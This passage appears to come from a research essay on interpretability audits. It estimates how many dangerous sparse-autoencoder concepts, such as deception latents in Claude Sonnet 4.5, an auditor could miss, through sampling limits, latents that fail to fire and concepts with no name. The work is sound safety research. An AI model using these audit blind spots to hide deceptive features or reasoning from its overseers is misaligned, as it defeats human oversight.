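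The estimate does not show how many concepts remain unseen. The 6 per cent might consist of about 6,000 concepts that each turn up once in 100,000 draws, or 6 million that each turn up once in 100 million. Either would produce about 600 concepts seen once. The estimate also weights every draw equally, so an auditor could reduce the chance of drawing a new concept to 0.1 per cent and still miss the only dangerous one.

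Paulo and Belrose's results allow a similar calculation for latents instead of concepts. They trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M with different seeds, and on average about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If each SAE is treated as one draw, roughly a third of the latents in a tenth SAE, or about 11,000, would probably be new. The share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This does not imply 11,000 new concepts, because many of the new latents would be different ways of dividing familiar information.

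### What an unsuccessful search can rule out

An auditor who finds nothing can use the rule of three. Suppose a share p of all latents are important. The chance that n randomly chosen latents include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

If an auditor checks 3,000 random latents and finds no important ones, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of all the latents are important. A dictionary of a million latents could still include about 1,000 important ones.

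A stronger assurance takes far more work. To show that fewer than 20 latents in a million were important, the auditor would have to check about 150,000 without finding an important one, which would take 12,500 hours at five minutes each. If only one latent were important, the auditor would have to check 95 per cent of the dictionary to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. None of these checks would cover concepts that have no latent in the dictionary.

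### Why real searches do not meet the conditions

Both calculations require random sampling, but open searches deliberately rank the latents and read those at the top. Finding nothing there is stronger evidence than the rule of three implies if the ranking is good, and weaker evidence if important latents rank low. Unless we know how well the ranking works, we can't use the absence of deception latents among those that changed most in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set a limit on how many there are.

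Random tokens may not be independent draws. A thousand tokens from one conversation about Korean history will mostly repeat the same concepts, so they provide much less information than a thousand tokens from different conversations. Good-Turing also estimates the chance of finding something new only in more text of the same kind, so the estimate may not apply if a model's future users ask about other things.

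The calculations also assume that the auditor recognises every important latent on sight. If the auditor would recognise only a share r of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (r × n). For the 3,000 latents above, a 50 per cent recognition rate raises the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 per million, and a 10 per cent rate raises it to 10,000. If the auditor would never recognise some kind of latent, checking more latents sets no limit on how common that kind is.

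Mistakes in naming can raise or lower the Good-Turing estimate. If the labelling model gives familiar names to 200 of the 600 concepts seen once, the estimate falls from 6 to 4 per cent. If it labels the same concept "lying" one time and "dishonesty" another, it may count one concept seen twice as two concepts seen once, which raises the estimate.

A latent can also fail to activate on text about its own concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked whether the new texts activated the latent too. Of 1,347 latents with highly accurate descriptions, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

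The new texts did not cause these failures, because in a blind comparison people rated 79 per cent of the failed texts they checked as indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83 per cent for genuine examples. The problem may be more common than Tian and colleagues measured, because they had to exclude nearly 80 per cent of the latents they sampled, including all those too rare to supply 15 examples. They also found that latents in wider SAEs were less reliable on average, so a dictionary with more concepts may detect each one less often.

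### Concepts without a name

A reviewer may also look at an important concept and have no word for it. Automated labelling makes this more likely. The language model that writes the labels learned from human writing, so it tends to choose the nearest familiar description. If that description predicts the latent's activity poorly, the latent gets a low score, and an auditor who reads only latents with reliable labels will never see it.

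The best-known attempt to get around this problem involves chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it might use ideas that chess players have no name for. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for such ideas in AlphaZero.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from lines it had considered and rejected. The search produced many unnamed candidates, which they narrowed down with two tests that did not require names.

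To test whether another program could learn a candidate concept, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed it, then checked whether this version chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. To test whether the concept was new to people, they measured how well they could rebuild its direction from activations on AlphaZero's own games and from activations on human games. They kept the concepts whose directions they could rebuild less well from the human games.

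Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They looked for the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, so they had apparently learned something from the examples without a definition.

With only four players, it is hard to separate the effect of learning a concept from the effects of general practice or differences in puzzle difficulty. Chess also made the study much easier than an audit would be. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so the researchers could treat its moves as the correct answers and measure learning by counting how often players found them. They were also looking for useful ideas, and could narrow the search by comparing chosen and rejected lines of play. An auditor worried about an unforeseen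 danger has no comparable correct answer to check against.

Part of the approach could still work for unnamed latents. Researchers could show a reviewer texts that activate a latent, then ask which new texts will also activate it, or how strengthening it will change the model's behavior. A reviewer who predicts correctly has learned something about the latent, even without a word for it. However, the grandmasters were among the best players in the world and worked on a small number of concepts that software had already selected, and nobody could give a million latents that much attention.
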